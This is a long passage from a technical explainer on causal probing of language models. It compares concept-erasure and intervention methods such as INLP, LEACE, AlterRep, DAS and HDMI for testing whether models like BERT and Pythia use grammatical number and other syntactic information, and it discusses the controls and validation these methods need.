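In their INLP runs, random deletion did more harm than deleting dependency labels or the finer tags, so those runs can't show whether BERT uses either. With mean projection and LEACE, which deleted 41 directions for the dependency labels instead of 779, random deletion had little effect, while deleting the labels still had a clear one. BERT seems to use dependency labels here, but losing them lowers its performance by about 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original study.

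Averages over all words can also hide an effect. Elazar and colleagues deleted the linear traces of the 12 part-of-speech tags from BERT's representations, then measured how well it predicted hidden words of each type. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" but only from 43% to 34% on nouns, so a test that scored only nouns would have shown little of the damage. Without the tags, BERT tended to replace function words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate".

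### Grammatical number in BERT

Reproducing a visible word doesn't obviously require syntax, so a null result on that task might only mean that the task was too easy. Lasri and colleagues therefore require a task that a model can solve only by using the property. They chose the agreement test described earlier ("goes" or "go"), with sentences from Wikipedia. BERT does well on this test, so it must have access to the subject's number.

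They used INLP to delete number from one word at one layer of BERT-base, either from the subject noun or from the masked verb. It took between 13 and 70 directions at every layer above the input. Agreement accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

| Deleted from | Layers 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject noun | 27–32 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
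| Masked verb | 0–1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Deleting the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most one point at any of these layers. This is much better evidence than the dependency-label result, because the deletions were small, the random controls had little effect, and the task required the property.

The table also shows that BERT relies on number at the noun in early layers and at the verb by layer 10. Lasri and colleagues place the transfer between layers 3 and 8. To find the route, they blocked attention between words. Stopping the verb from attending to the noun lowered performance by only about 10 points, even across many layers, but stopping every word from attending to the noun lowered it by up to 40. So most of the information reaches the verb through other words in the sentence.

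At layer 8, deleting grammatical number from the noun lowers performance by 4 points and deleting it from the verb does not lower it, although BERT clearly still needs number. By that layer a probe can read number at both positions, and the words in between may carry it as well, so later layers can presumably replace whatever one deletion removes. An experimenter who edited only the verb at layer 8 would get a false negative even after removing every linear trace of number from its embedding, because the redundancy is between words rather than within one embedding.

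### A probe for nouns can miss the verbs

Lasri and colleagues also found that deleting the noun directions from the masked verb did no harm, and neither did deleting the verb directions from the noun. BERT evidently encodes number in separate parts of the embedding space for the two word classes. Using a probe trained only on nouns to edit verbs would therefore give a null result, however accurate the probe was on nouns.

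Pooling the training data doesn't solve this. A single linear probe trained on both nouns and verbs predicted grammatical number almost perfectly from either. But deleting the directions found with the pooled data harmed agreement at the noun and had little effect at the verb.

A linear probe can miss a property when its encodings in two classes of words cancel out. Suppose a direction has the value +1 for singular nouns and plural verbs, and −1 for plural nouns and singular verbs. With equal numbers of each, the singular and plural averages are both 0, so a linear probe trained on all the words together finds nothing to delete, even though number is perfectly readable within either class. Lasri and colleagues found that noun and verb probes pointed in roughly opposite directions in BERT's first six layers. The INLP paper warns of the same problem with gender, which may be unreadable across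 a whole dataset but still readable among the nurses in it.

This is a reason to check a parse-tree probe on the words and constructions that the experiment will edit, especially if the probe was trained on newspaper text, as Tucker and colleagues' probes were.

### What survives removal, and what does not

Non-linear traces survive all of these methods. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier could no longer tell male-associated words from female-associated ones (49.3% accuracy), but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. After RLACE, non-linear classifiers scored above 90%. BERT's later layers are non-linear, so they might use information that a linear probe can't detect. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) extends removal to such traces by matching the whole distribution of embeddings across the property's values, not only the average. The user must choose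 how many dimensions to keep, and removing more of the property also removes more of the other information. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can stop every non-linear model from recovering a property without badly damaging the embedding, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

Later layers can also recompute a deleted property. When Elazar and colleagues deleted information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers and left the words visible, probes on the following layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. *LEACE* addresses this by deleting the property at every layer in turn, fitting each deletion to the output of the layers already edited. INLP does too much damage to be used this way.

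Using LEACE to delete part-of-speech information at every layer raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletions left it at 0.69. In the larger Pythia 12B, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that a model would get by guessing from word frequencies alone. The loss of part-of-speech information seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

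Part of the trouble may be that the edited embeddings are unlike anything the model has processed. A noun in an English sentence is normally singular or plural, so an embedding with no number matches no real sentence. The same is true of an embedding of an ambiguous sentence that encodes neither parse. Random deletions don't control for this, because they leave the property in place. AlterRep uses INLP's directions to push an embedding towards the property's other value instead of deleting the property.

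Deleting a direction and pushing embeddings along it can have very different effects, as a recent experiment outside syntax shows. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for the single direction that best separates English from Chinese at each layer of two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Given Chinese prompts, Qwen normally produced text with 89% Chinese characters. Deleting the direction in an early or middle layer left that figure unchanged. Deletion had a large effect only at the last of the 24 layers, where it cut the figure to 18%. But pushing embeddings along the same direction towards English did switch the output in the middle layers, and at layer 18 it left almost no Chinese. Random pushes of the same size had little effect.

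Srivastav takes the surviving Chinese as a sign that the models encode language with some redundancy, in more than one direction. That is plausible, since the experiment deleted one direction and did not look for others as INLP would. The size of the edits may also matter. Deletion moves an embedding about half the distance from Chinese to English, whereas the push at layer 18 was twice the full distance. Either way, someone who had only tried deletion in the middle layers would have recorded a null result for a direction that can control the output.

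## Finding the edit from the model's own output

The editing methods described so far all choose what to edit from labelled examples, without using the model's output, so a probe can find a copy of the parse that the later layers don't use. Other methods try out edits on the model and keep the ones that change the output as intended. Editing an unused copy doesn't change the output, so these methods would discard that edit.

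### Swapping one direction between two sentences

The best-known method of this kind is distributed alignment search, or DAS, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. Studies of syntax mostly use a simple version:

1. Write pairs of sentences that differ in one property and call for different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". Call one sentence the base and the other the source.
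2. Run the model on both, and record their embeddings b and s at the same layer and the same place in the sentence.
3. Rotate the embedding space so that its first axis points along a direction a. Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, and rotate back.
4. Run the remaining layers on the edited embedding. Keep the model's weights fixed, and adjust a by gradient descent to make the source's next word more probable.
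5. Repeat this over a few hundred pairs, then test the finished direction on new pairs.

If a has length 1, step 3 comes down to

```
b′ = b + (a·s − a·b) a
```

The swap leaves everything at right angles to a as it was in the base sentence. DAS can also swap several directions at once, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that learns how many to swap.

Suppose that the later layers in the two-copy example read only copy 1. Without noise, the base is (1, 1) and the source is (−1, −1). The ordinary probe's edit left copy 1 at 0.98, while a swap along copy 1 alone would set it to −1. DAS moves it further, using the direction that lowers copy 1 the most. That direction is about (0.92, 0.38), and swapping along it turns (1, 1) into (−1.41, 0). This avoids the false negative. But training rewards any change in the output, so the direction includes some of copy 2, and the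 difference between the two sentences on copy 2 pushes copy 1 beyond its usual value. The overshoot does little harm here, but the same arithmetic can produce an effect from parts of the embedding that the model doesn't use at all.

DAS can't be trained directly on Tucker and colleagues' ambiguous sentences. The telescope sentence has the same words under either parse, so the model gives it the same embeddings, and there is no source sentence with different embeddings to swap in. DAS studies therefore use pairs of sentences with different words and test one property at a time, such as the subject's number, instead of a whole parse tree.

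### How DAS compared with probes

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared DAS with linear probes and several other ways of choosing a direction. They built 29 tasks, all but one from SyntaxGym, an existing set of grammar tests, and used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each task, they fitted a direction at every layer and every part of the sentence template on 400 pairs, then tested it on another 100. All the methods used the same swap, so only the direction differed. For a probe, the direction was its weight vector.

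They scored each swap by how much it changed the odds between the two possible next words:

```
score = log [ p(is)/p(are) before the swap  ×  p(are)/p(is) after the swap ]
```

A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 3.7 means it multiplied the odds in favour of the source's word by about 40. Each layer's score comes from the part of the sentence where the swap worked best, and the final score is the average over the layers.

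DAS might do well only because it trains on the output. To check this, Arora and colleagues replaced each pair of correct next words with "dog" and "give" and ran the methods again. A model has no reason to choose between those two words according to the number of the subject, so any success here shows what a method can force a model to do. The table shows the average scores before and after subtracting this control:

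| Pythia model | DAS | Linear probe | DAS minus control | Linear probe minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

Before the subtraction, DAS scored about three times as high as the probes in the larger models, but afterward the probes scored higher in every model with at least 160 million parameters. The control necessarily penalizes probes less, because they don't use the output words and so find the same direction in both tasks. Still, DAS could clearly make a model do things it had never learned to do, and it even found directions that changed the output of an untrained 1-billion-parameter Pythia.

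The probes' scores are fairly reassuring about false negatives. Random directions scored 0.05 or less, so the probes' directions usually included something the model uses. But these scores are averages over 29 tasks and over the best place to edit at each layer, so a probe could still miss badly on any one task.

### Islands and filler-gap dependencies

Two studies from 2026 use DAS to examine a harder piece of syntax. In "I know what she saw", the word "what" is the object of "saw", so the usual object position after the verb is empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty position the gap. "I know that she saw" has no filler and still needs an object. A model that tracks the link between filler and gap should therefore predict a full stop after "what she saw" and a word such as "the" after "that she saw".

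Some phrases, called islands, block the dependency. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong to most people, but "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) studied 33 such phrases, which people had rated for acceptability. Across 25 language models, the correlation between the human ratings and how strongly the model predicted a gap ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

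They then trained DAS on plain sentences like "I saw what she got" in three small models (GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B), and applied the resulting directions to the sentences with "and". The swaps had stronger effects for phrases where the model gave a gap a higher probability. This suggests that the models use the same mechanism in both kinds of sentence and islands partly block it.

To look for the block itself, Boguraev and Mahowald took eight clearly acceptable and eight clearly unacceptable phrases. They used six of each to train DAS to make the unacceptable phrases behave like the acceptable ones, then tested it on the rest. The directions it found worked on the new phrases. At the word "and" in layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the score was 5.03 after subtracting the score of a control trained with flipped labels. Phrases of middling acceptability also tended to fall in the middle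 of these directions, although training had used only the extremes. There is no obvious reason to expect this if the directions simply forced a full stop.

It is less clear what the directions encode. A simple classifier could sort all 16 phrases correctly from the averaged word vectors of the first verb phrase, with no information about sentence structure. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that their directions might track something like whether the first verb takes an object. The original DAS paper had a similar problem. It found a direction that matched a relation between word meanings perfectly, but closer inspection showed that it was made up of information about the individual words.

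Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, tested whether a direction carries over between two constructions that look quite different. One was questions ("What did the student read?"), and the other was topicalization ("The book, the author read"), which is rare in English. Their model had the design of the smallest GPT-2 and had trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 12. They used the same kind of score as CausalGym, taken at the best layer:

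| DAS trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Much of the effect carried over, which is hard to explain if each direction only fitted its own template. The scores were also only about 0.8 after the first million words of training. If DAS had been forcing the output, they should have been higher even in a barely trained model. Punctuation remains a possible confound, because a filler leads the model to predict a question mark or a full stop in both constructions. Desai and Nair say that they need more complex materials to rule this out.

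### Editing without a probe

Khorasani and colleagues go a step further and do without both the probe and the source sentence. Their method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), takes a sentence such as "The key [blank] on the table", where the model prefers "is", and changes the embedding to favour "are":

```
L(h) = logit of "are" − logit of "is"
repeat:   h ← h + α · ∇L(h)
```

They tested HDMI on sentences from Wikipedia in which the verb has to agree with its subject. They compared it with AlterRep and with two gradient edits through a probe: FGSM, which takes a single step, and PGD, which takes many small ones. The table gives completeness (how fully the edit changed the subject's number) and reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity:

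| Method | Llama 3 8B: completeness | Llama 3 8B: reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Pythia-70M: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

(Another table in the paper gives PGD's scores on Pythia-70M as 0.54 and 0.47, the same as on Llama, which may be a copying error.)

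HDMI raises the new verb's logit and also lowers the original verb's. Lowering it matters because a change that makes "are" more likely can make "is" more likely too. When the researchers only raised the new verb's logit, completeness on Llama fell from 0.94 to 0.74.

These scores are good, but they don't show that the model uses grammatical number. They come from separate probes that read the edited embeddings, and the method guarantees the change in the output. Khorasani and colleagues mostly edited the final layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, plus a constant. If w_are and w_is are the two sets of weights, the gradient of L is always w_are − w_is. With their 30 steps of size 1, HDMI therefore adds the same vector, 30 · (w_are − w_is), for every sentence. This always raises L by 30 · ||w_are − w_is||², even in a model whose verb choices are random.

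HDMI effectively reverses the usual test by forcing the output to change and checking whether the number a probe detects also changes. The high completeness suggests that number and the choice of verb are closely linked in the final embedding. This is expected because the model is about to predict a verb, and the probe may be detecting that prediction.

At an earlier layer, HDMI's gradient would pass through the later layers and depend on the sentence. But the method would be very similar to the adversarial attacks that Tucker and colleagues wanted to avoid, because it follows the gradient of the output.

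### The "interpretability illusion"

DAS is more constrained than HDMI, because one direction has to work for many sentences and the size of each change comes from a real source sentence. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can still produce the right change in the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units:

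```
hidden units = (x, 0, x)
output       = 0 · unit 1 + 2 · unit 2 + 1 · unit 3
```

Only unit 3 carries x to the output. Unit 1 also holds x but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 would affect the output but is always zero. If we run the network on 1 and swap in the value from a run on 5 along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally, the difference of 4 in unit 1 is split between the two units, so (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as if the edit had changed x. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The direction combines an unused unit that varies with the input and a dormant one that can change the output, and swapping the value of either unit alone would have had no effect.

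They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task about Mary and John. They used DAS to look for information about which name came first, both in the embedding and inside a nearby feed-forward layer. This layer expands to 3,072 hidden units before shrinking back to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on anything. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with anything over 100% meaning that the preference reversed on average:

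| What the experimenters swapped | In the embedding | In the feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 140.7% | 46.7% |
| That direction without its unused part | 127.5% | 13.5% |
| Everything | 123.6% | −8% |

In the embedding, all three swaps had similar effects. (For this column, "unused" means the part that the three heads copying the name don't read.) In the feed-forward layer, the effect mostly disappeared without the unused part, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues could find an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

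Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, several of whom had helped to develop DAS, rejected the word "illusion". They regard these directions as real facts about how a network spreads information over its units. They also showed that removing the unused part is a poor test. In the three-unit network, it leaves the direction of unit 3, which really does carry the signal, with only 20% of its effect. The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction gives 40%, so the test ranks the two the wrong way round. (Wu and colleagues add that rescaling what remains to length 1, as Makelov's code does, would make the loss larger. In this network it actually restores the full effect of both directions, so the test can't tell them apart.)

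Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The 46.7% effect in the feed-forward layer switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the experiment, DAS switched 70% of answers when applied to the embedding and 4% when applied to the feed-forward layer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often share a signal, so shifting nearly half of the preference from one place is a lot. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

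The two groups largely agree on the numbers for the name task, and both get good results from the embedding. The result with random weights is hard to reconcile with the view that DAS had found something specific to that layer. But this result matters less for tests of syntax, which usually edit embeddings. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS on embeddings because all the later processing at a word passes through its embedding. This isn't a complete safeguard, because CausalGym also edited embeddings and DAS could still control the choice between "dog" and "give".

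### Controls for edits trained on the output

The direction should at least work on sentences outside the training set, and preferably on a different construction. Transferring from topicalization to questions, as Desai and Nair do, is a much harder test than putting new nouns in the same template.

Arbitrary output words provide two further checks. Arora and colleagues trained a new direction to control "dog" and "give", which measures how much the method can force. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) kept the directions they had already trained for agreement and tested whether these also changed the choice between "dog" and "run", which shows whether a particular direction is specific to grammar. Both checks are worth doing because a direction that DAS forced to control "is"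 and "are" could easily have no effect on "dog" and "run".

Boguraev and colleagues also tested each direction on unrelated constructions, where it should fail. Where possible, they tested it on new grammatical continuations too, where it should succeed. A direction that only makes "are" more likely shouldn't help with other plural verbs. They used four models and 15 languages, though not every construction exists in every language. Directions trained in one language had significantly larger effects on the same construction in other languages than on the controls. Transfer was also stronger between languages with more similar grammar, which would be odd if DAS were just making particular words more likely.

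An untrained copy of the model is another useful control. Any effect there can't come from syntax the model has learned.

### Which mistake each method tends to make

Probes trained on labels mostly risk false negatives. An edit trained on the output looks for anything that works, so its typical mistake is a false positive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a probe-based edit changes the output in 50% of models that use a property and 5% of those that don't. For an edit trained on the output, suppose the figures are 95% and 50%. Starting from a 50% chance that the model uses the property, the results would change that chance as follows:

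| Type of edit | Chance after a positive result | Chance after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on labels | 91% | 34% |
| Edit trained on the output | 66% | 9% |

A null result from the probe and a positive result from DAS are hard to interpret together. If the two methods' errors are independent, the results cancel and the chance that the model uses the syntax stays at 50%. If good controls cut DAS's false positive rate from 50% to 10% without raising its false negative rate, the same pair of results would raise that chance to 83%.

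Edits trained on the output can also miss information. When Wu and colleagues trained DAS separately on each attention head in one layer of GPT-2, it never switched the model's answer, but it switched about 48% of answers when they used the layer's whole attention output. The information was evidently spread across the heads. Arora and colleagues similarly found that in the middle layers of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, information about whether a sentence allows "any" was spread over several words, so DAS at only one of those words could miss it.

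## Checking that the edit did what was intended

A null result means little unless the edit changed the property. The basic test checks this with the same probe that guided the edit. But the edit runs until that probe gives the target reading, so the check will pass whether or not the property changed. An edit can also change too much and shift the output of a model that doesn't use the property.

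### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

In 2024, Canby and colleagues posted a framework for checking edits, which they published in December 2025. They train validation probes on separate sentences and never use them for editing. After an edit, one validation probe measures the property that should have changed, and another measures a property that should have stayed the same.

Suppose an edit should make the subject of "The boy with the keys [blank] the door" plural, without affecting the number of the distractor noun "keys". Let p be the second probe's probabilities for "keys" before the edit and q its probabilities afterwards. The scores are

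```
completeness = first probe's probability for the target value, after the edit
selectivity  = 1 − TV(p, q) / m
reliability  = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)
```

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The largest possible distance from p, written m, is 1 minus the smallest probability in p. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the distance is 0.20, m is 0.95, and selectivity is 0.79.

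An edit that deletes a property has no target value, so the ideal reading is an even split among its possible values. For a property with k values, completeness is 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · TV(reading, even split).

The researchers average completeness and selectivity over the test sentences and define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two averages. Reliability is low if either score is low, so an edit that does nothing has a reliability close to zero even though it is perfectly selective.

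### The scores in BERT

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using Wikipedia sentences in which a masked verb has to agree with its subject. They trained the editing probes on 40% of the sentences and the validation probes on another 40%, and kept the rest for testing. Each method edited the embedding of the masked verb. These are the final-layer scores, with each method at the strength that gave it the highest reliability:

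| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, sets a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear, sets a new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear, sets a new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Non-linear, sets a new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, deletes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
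| RLACE | Linear, deletes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

For AlterRep, the unrounded selectivity is 0.7162, so its reliability is 2 · 1 · 0.7162 / 1.7162 = 0.8346.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduces AlterRep. The method first runs INLP to find several directions that separate the property's two values. It then reverses any component of the embedding along these directions that indicates the wrong value, rescales the components along all of them by a chosen factor, and leaves the rest of the embedding unchanged.

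In the two-copy example, without rescaling, AlterRep with one INLP direction turns (1, 1) into (0.98, −1.02), as the ordinary probe's edit did. With both directions, it gives (−1, −1). So whether AlterRep flips both copies depends on how many directions it uses.

The non-linear methods borrow their procedures from attacks on image classifiers. If L is the probe's loss relative to the target value, FGSM takes a single step:

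```
h′ = h − ε · sign(∇L(h))
```

FGSM moves every number with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε, whatever the size of its gradient. PGD takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps every number within ε of its starting point. AutoAttack combines several attacks. As with Adam, moving numbers regardless of gradient size can help to reach a neglected copy, and FGSM with ε = 2 would also turn (1, 1) into (−1, −1). But this also changes numbers that barely matter to the probe, which may be one reason for the low selectivity.

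The gradient edits' selectivity of 0.40 means that, on average, they disturbed the distractor's number more than deleting it would have. An edit that wiped out all trace of that number, so that the validation probe gave even odds, would still have a selectivity of at least 0.5. INLP, by contrast, deleted too little. Its completeness of 0.33 means that after the deletion the validation probe still gave, on average, about 83% probability to one of the two values.

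The selectivity scores are less reliable than the completeness scores. The validation probe for the subject's number was 99.4% accurate, but the one for the distractor's number was only 88.4% accurate, and always guessing "singular" would have been right about 82% of the time. Selectivity here also covers only damage to the distractor's number, so a score of 0.72 doesn't rule out damage to other information, such as meaning.

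Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion scores badly because the validation probes were never trained on embeddings without number information, so their readings may be unreliable. AlterRep and INLP used the same directions in this experiment, which supports the view that the problem is deletion itself rather than how the methods find directions.

### Different failures with the same reliability

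Whether a null result can be trusted depends on the edit's completeness rather than its reliability score, which also reflects selectivity. In Khorasani and colleagues' tests, AlterRep on Pythia-70M and INLP on BERT had similar reliability, at 0.49 and 0.46. AlterRep's completeness was nearly 1.00 but its selectivity was only 0.32, so the edit almost certainly changed what the validation probe detects and may have disrupted other things, which would make a positive result suspect. A null result would be suspect with INLP, because it left much of the property in place in BERT.

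The scores also vary between models. On one set of sentences with subordinate clauses, FGSM had a completeness of 1.00 in Llama 3 8B but only 0.13 in Pythia-70M. A researcher who relied on the Llama score, and then found no effect in Pythia, would be drawing conclusions from an edit that had mostly failed. Anyone who reports a null result should measure completeness in the same model and layer, on the same kind of sentence.

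### Linear edits in the middle layers

The most reliable method in Canby and colleagues' experiment depended on the layer. All three gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 of BERT, but AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD at layer 4 had the highest reliability of any method at any layer. (In a summary of the published version, Canby and colleagues say that non-linear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones.) They suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in the earlier layers. A mostly linear output step has to read the choice of verb from the final embedding, while earlier embeddings still pass through many non-linear steps.

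More complete edits also changed BERT's behaviour more. Before editing, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 98.6% of the test sentences. AlterRep removed nearly all of that accuracy at most strengths. The gradient methods could lower it as much, but only at strengths beyond those in the table, where completeness was nearly perfect and selectivity even lower. The researchers measured this only in the final layer, where a verb's number and the model's prediction are almost the same thing, so the link between completeness and behaviour may be weaker in earlier layers.

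Together, these results suggest that a linear edit in a middle layer can give a null result just because it is incomplete. The model may still use a non-linear trace of the property that the edit did not remove. This is an inference, because the scores by layer measure only reliability, and a linear edit could also be unreliable in the middle layers because it disturbs too much.

There is also evidence that linear edits can work there. Ravfogel and colleagues tested BERT-base on sentences such as "The skater that the officers love [blank] happy". To choose "is", the model has to recognise that the blank is outside the relative clause "that the officers love". They used AlterRep to make the blank's embedding encode that it was inside the clause, which should make "are" more likely. At layer 7, this raised the average probability of the wrong verb by 14 percentage points, from about 8%. Edits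 in the other direction lowered it by at most 2 points, but it was already low. In sentences that BERT originally got wrong, these edits lowered it by up to 16 points.

The expected effects appeared only in layers 5 to 8, although probes could read the clause boundary accurately at every layer. According to the paper, null results need more caution than positive ones because the edits are linear and BERT is not. That warning applies most to layers 1 to 4. In the last layers, BERT had more plausibly finished using the boundary already, because AlterRep reliably changed number there, though number and clause boundaries may not behave alike.

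### A validation probe can have the same blind spot

Training a second probe on separate sentences protects against a probe that has memorised its data, but not against redundant copies of the syntactic information, because two probes trained the same way on the same kind of embedding will tend to find the same solution.

In the two-copy example, the ordinary edit turns (1, 1) into (0.98, −1.02). A validation probe that weights the copies in the same ratio of 1 to 100 then gives the new parse a probability of almost 1, and completeness is 1.00. But a probe that uses only copy 1 would give the new parse a probability of 0.12, the same as before the edit. If the model uses copy 1, the experimenter gets a null result despite the perfect completeness score.

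Canby and colleagues' way of choosing validation probes doesn't help here. They tried linear and non-linear designs and kept the most accurate, which in this example would be the one that relies most on copy 2. They got similar results with linear validation probes, but both designs could fail in the same way.

A probe trained before an edit can fail afterwards even when the embeddings still contain the information it was trained to detect. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took embeddings of maths problems in 11 languages from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They deleted the ten directions that best separated the languages' average embeddings. A probe that had identified the language perfectly before the deletion was only 24% to 36% accurate afterwards in three of the models. But new probes trained on the edited embeddings were still more than 99.7%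 accurate.

The first measure is the one that resembles a validation probe, which is never trained on edited embeddings. Canby and colleagues chose this design because the language model isn't retrained after an edit either, so it may be unable to use information that only a new probe can find. But the model's later layers differ from the old probe, and they may already use information that the probe doesn't.

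Some further checks follow from this. They are suggestions, not established practice:

- Train validation probes on different parts of the embedding, such as the first and last 384 numbers in BERT-base, and report the lowest completeness. Tucker and colleagues found that each half carries a lot of information about word depth, so such probes should be accurate enough to use.
- Train a validation probe with dropout. In the two-copy example, a dropout rate of 0.4 gives a reading of −0.57 after the ordinary edit, where a full switch would give −1. This reveals the problem less clearly than a probe on copy 1 alone, but nobody has to know where the copies are.
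- Edit all the test sentences towards the same value, then train a new probe to tell which ones originally had the other value. If it succeeds, some trace of the original value may have survived. It might also just be detecting how far the edit moved each embedding, so success is a warning and not proof.

All of these checks can also detect copies of the syntactic information that the model never uses. A low score means the edit left something behind, which makes a null result hard to interpret. High scores on all of the checks would make a missed copy much less likely.

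### Edits that change correlated properties

As Kumar and colleagues proved, a probe can lean on a correlated property that it doesn't need. A small example shows why. Suppose number 1 encodes the property, number 2 encodes something else that the model needs, and the embeddings are

```
one value:    (1, 1)     (3, −1)
other value:  (−1, −1)   (−3, 1)
```

The sign of number 1 is enough to sort all four cases, but a probe that uses only number 1 leaves the two closest cases 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that adds the two numbers together puts all four 1.41 units away. A probe trained to leave the widest margin will therefore weight the numbers equally, and an edit that takes (1, 1) to (−1, −1) will reverse the sign of number 2 as well. If the model uses only number 2, its output changes and the experimenter gets a false positive.

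Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect number words such as "fifteen" and made sure that it did not use sentence length. They then used INLP to delete sentence length from its input. After enough rounds, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance (50%), and the drop was faster when sentence length and number words were more closely correlated. By the logic of amnesic probing, this drop would suggest that the classifier depended on sentence length, even though it did not.

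Canby and colleagues reply that such failures had been shown only for linear deletion, and only in tests of whether someone could still train a model to use the deleted property. Causal probing is used to study what an existing model already does. They also point out that in their experiment, edits that set a new value were much more reliable than deletions.

The reply is only partly convincing. Kumar and colleagues did fine-tune their models for each task, but in their main experiments they froze the classifier before deleting anything, so the damage did not depend on retraining. And their complaint is about collateral damage, which selectivity measures. The two deletion methods had the highest selectivity in Canby and colleagues' table, at 0.78. AlterRep was more reliable because of its completeness. The comparison is good evidence that setting a value avoids false negatives better than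 deletion does, but not that it avoids the false positives that worried Kumar and colleagues.

Part of the problem is avoidable. In Canby and colleagues' test sentences, about 14% of distractors were plural when the subject was singular, compared with about 29% when it was plural. They removed this correlation from the validation probes' training data, but left it in the editing probes' data to see how edits would perform under realistic conditions. Experimenters who write sentences from templates can remove it from both. Similarly, in their work on relative clauses, Ravfogel and colleagues used the same words inside and outside the clauses, and put every verb in the past tense so that its form wouldn't reveal whether the subject was singular or plural.

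### Random edits of the same size

A random edit shows how much the output changes when the edit to the embedding targets no particular feature. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated their experiment with ten sets of eight random directions, since they had used eight directions for relative clauses. In BERT-base, these edits changed the error rate only slightly and not in the predicted pattern. Random edits had larger effects in the smaller BERT models, so the control mattered more there.

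A random control edit usually deletes the same number of directions as the real edit, as in the random deletions that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. This can be too easy a test, because deleting 41 random directions from a 768-dimensional embedding removes only about 5% of its squared length on average, while directions that encode a property may account for much more of it. A fairer control would also move each embedding by the same distance as the real edit.

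Comparing an edit with a random control may not be enough to show that the edit did what was intended. Punglia and colleagues also deleted the ten directions along which the embeddings varied most, which they found without using any language labels. In the three models where the language edit had confused the original probe, this reduced the probe's accuracy to between 19% and 36%, about as much as deleting the language directions did. Deleting ten random directions left it at 100%. The language edit might therefore have had the same effect with any set of prominent directions.

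Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also repeated Elazar and colleagues' check of giving the correct labels back to BERT. For dependency labels, accuracy rose to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP. The unedited model scored 94%, so the labels gave BERT extra help. A full recovery therefore doesn't prove that the deletion removed nothing else.

### Edits that leave the normal range

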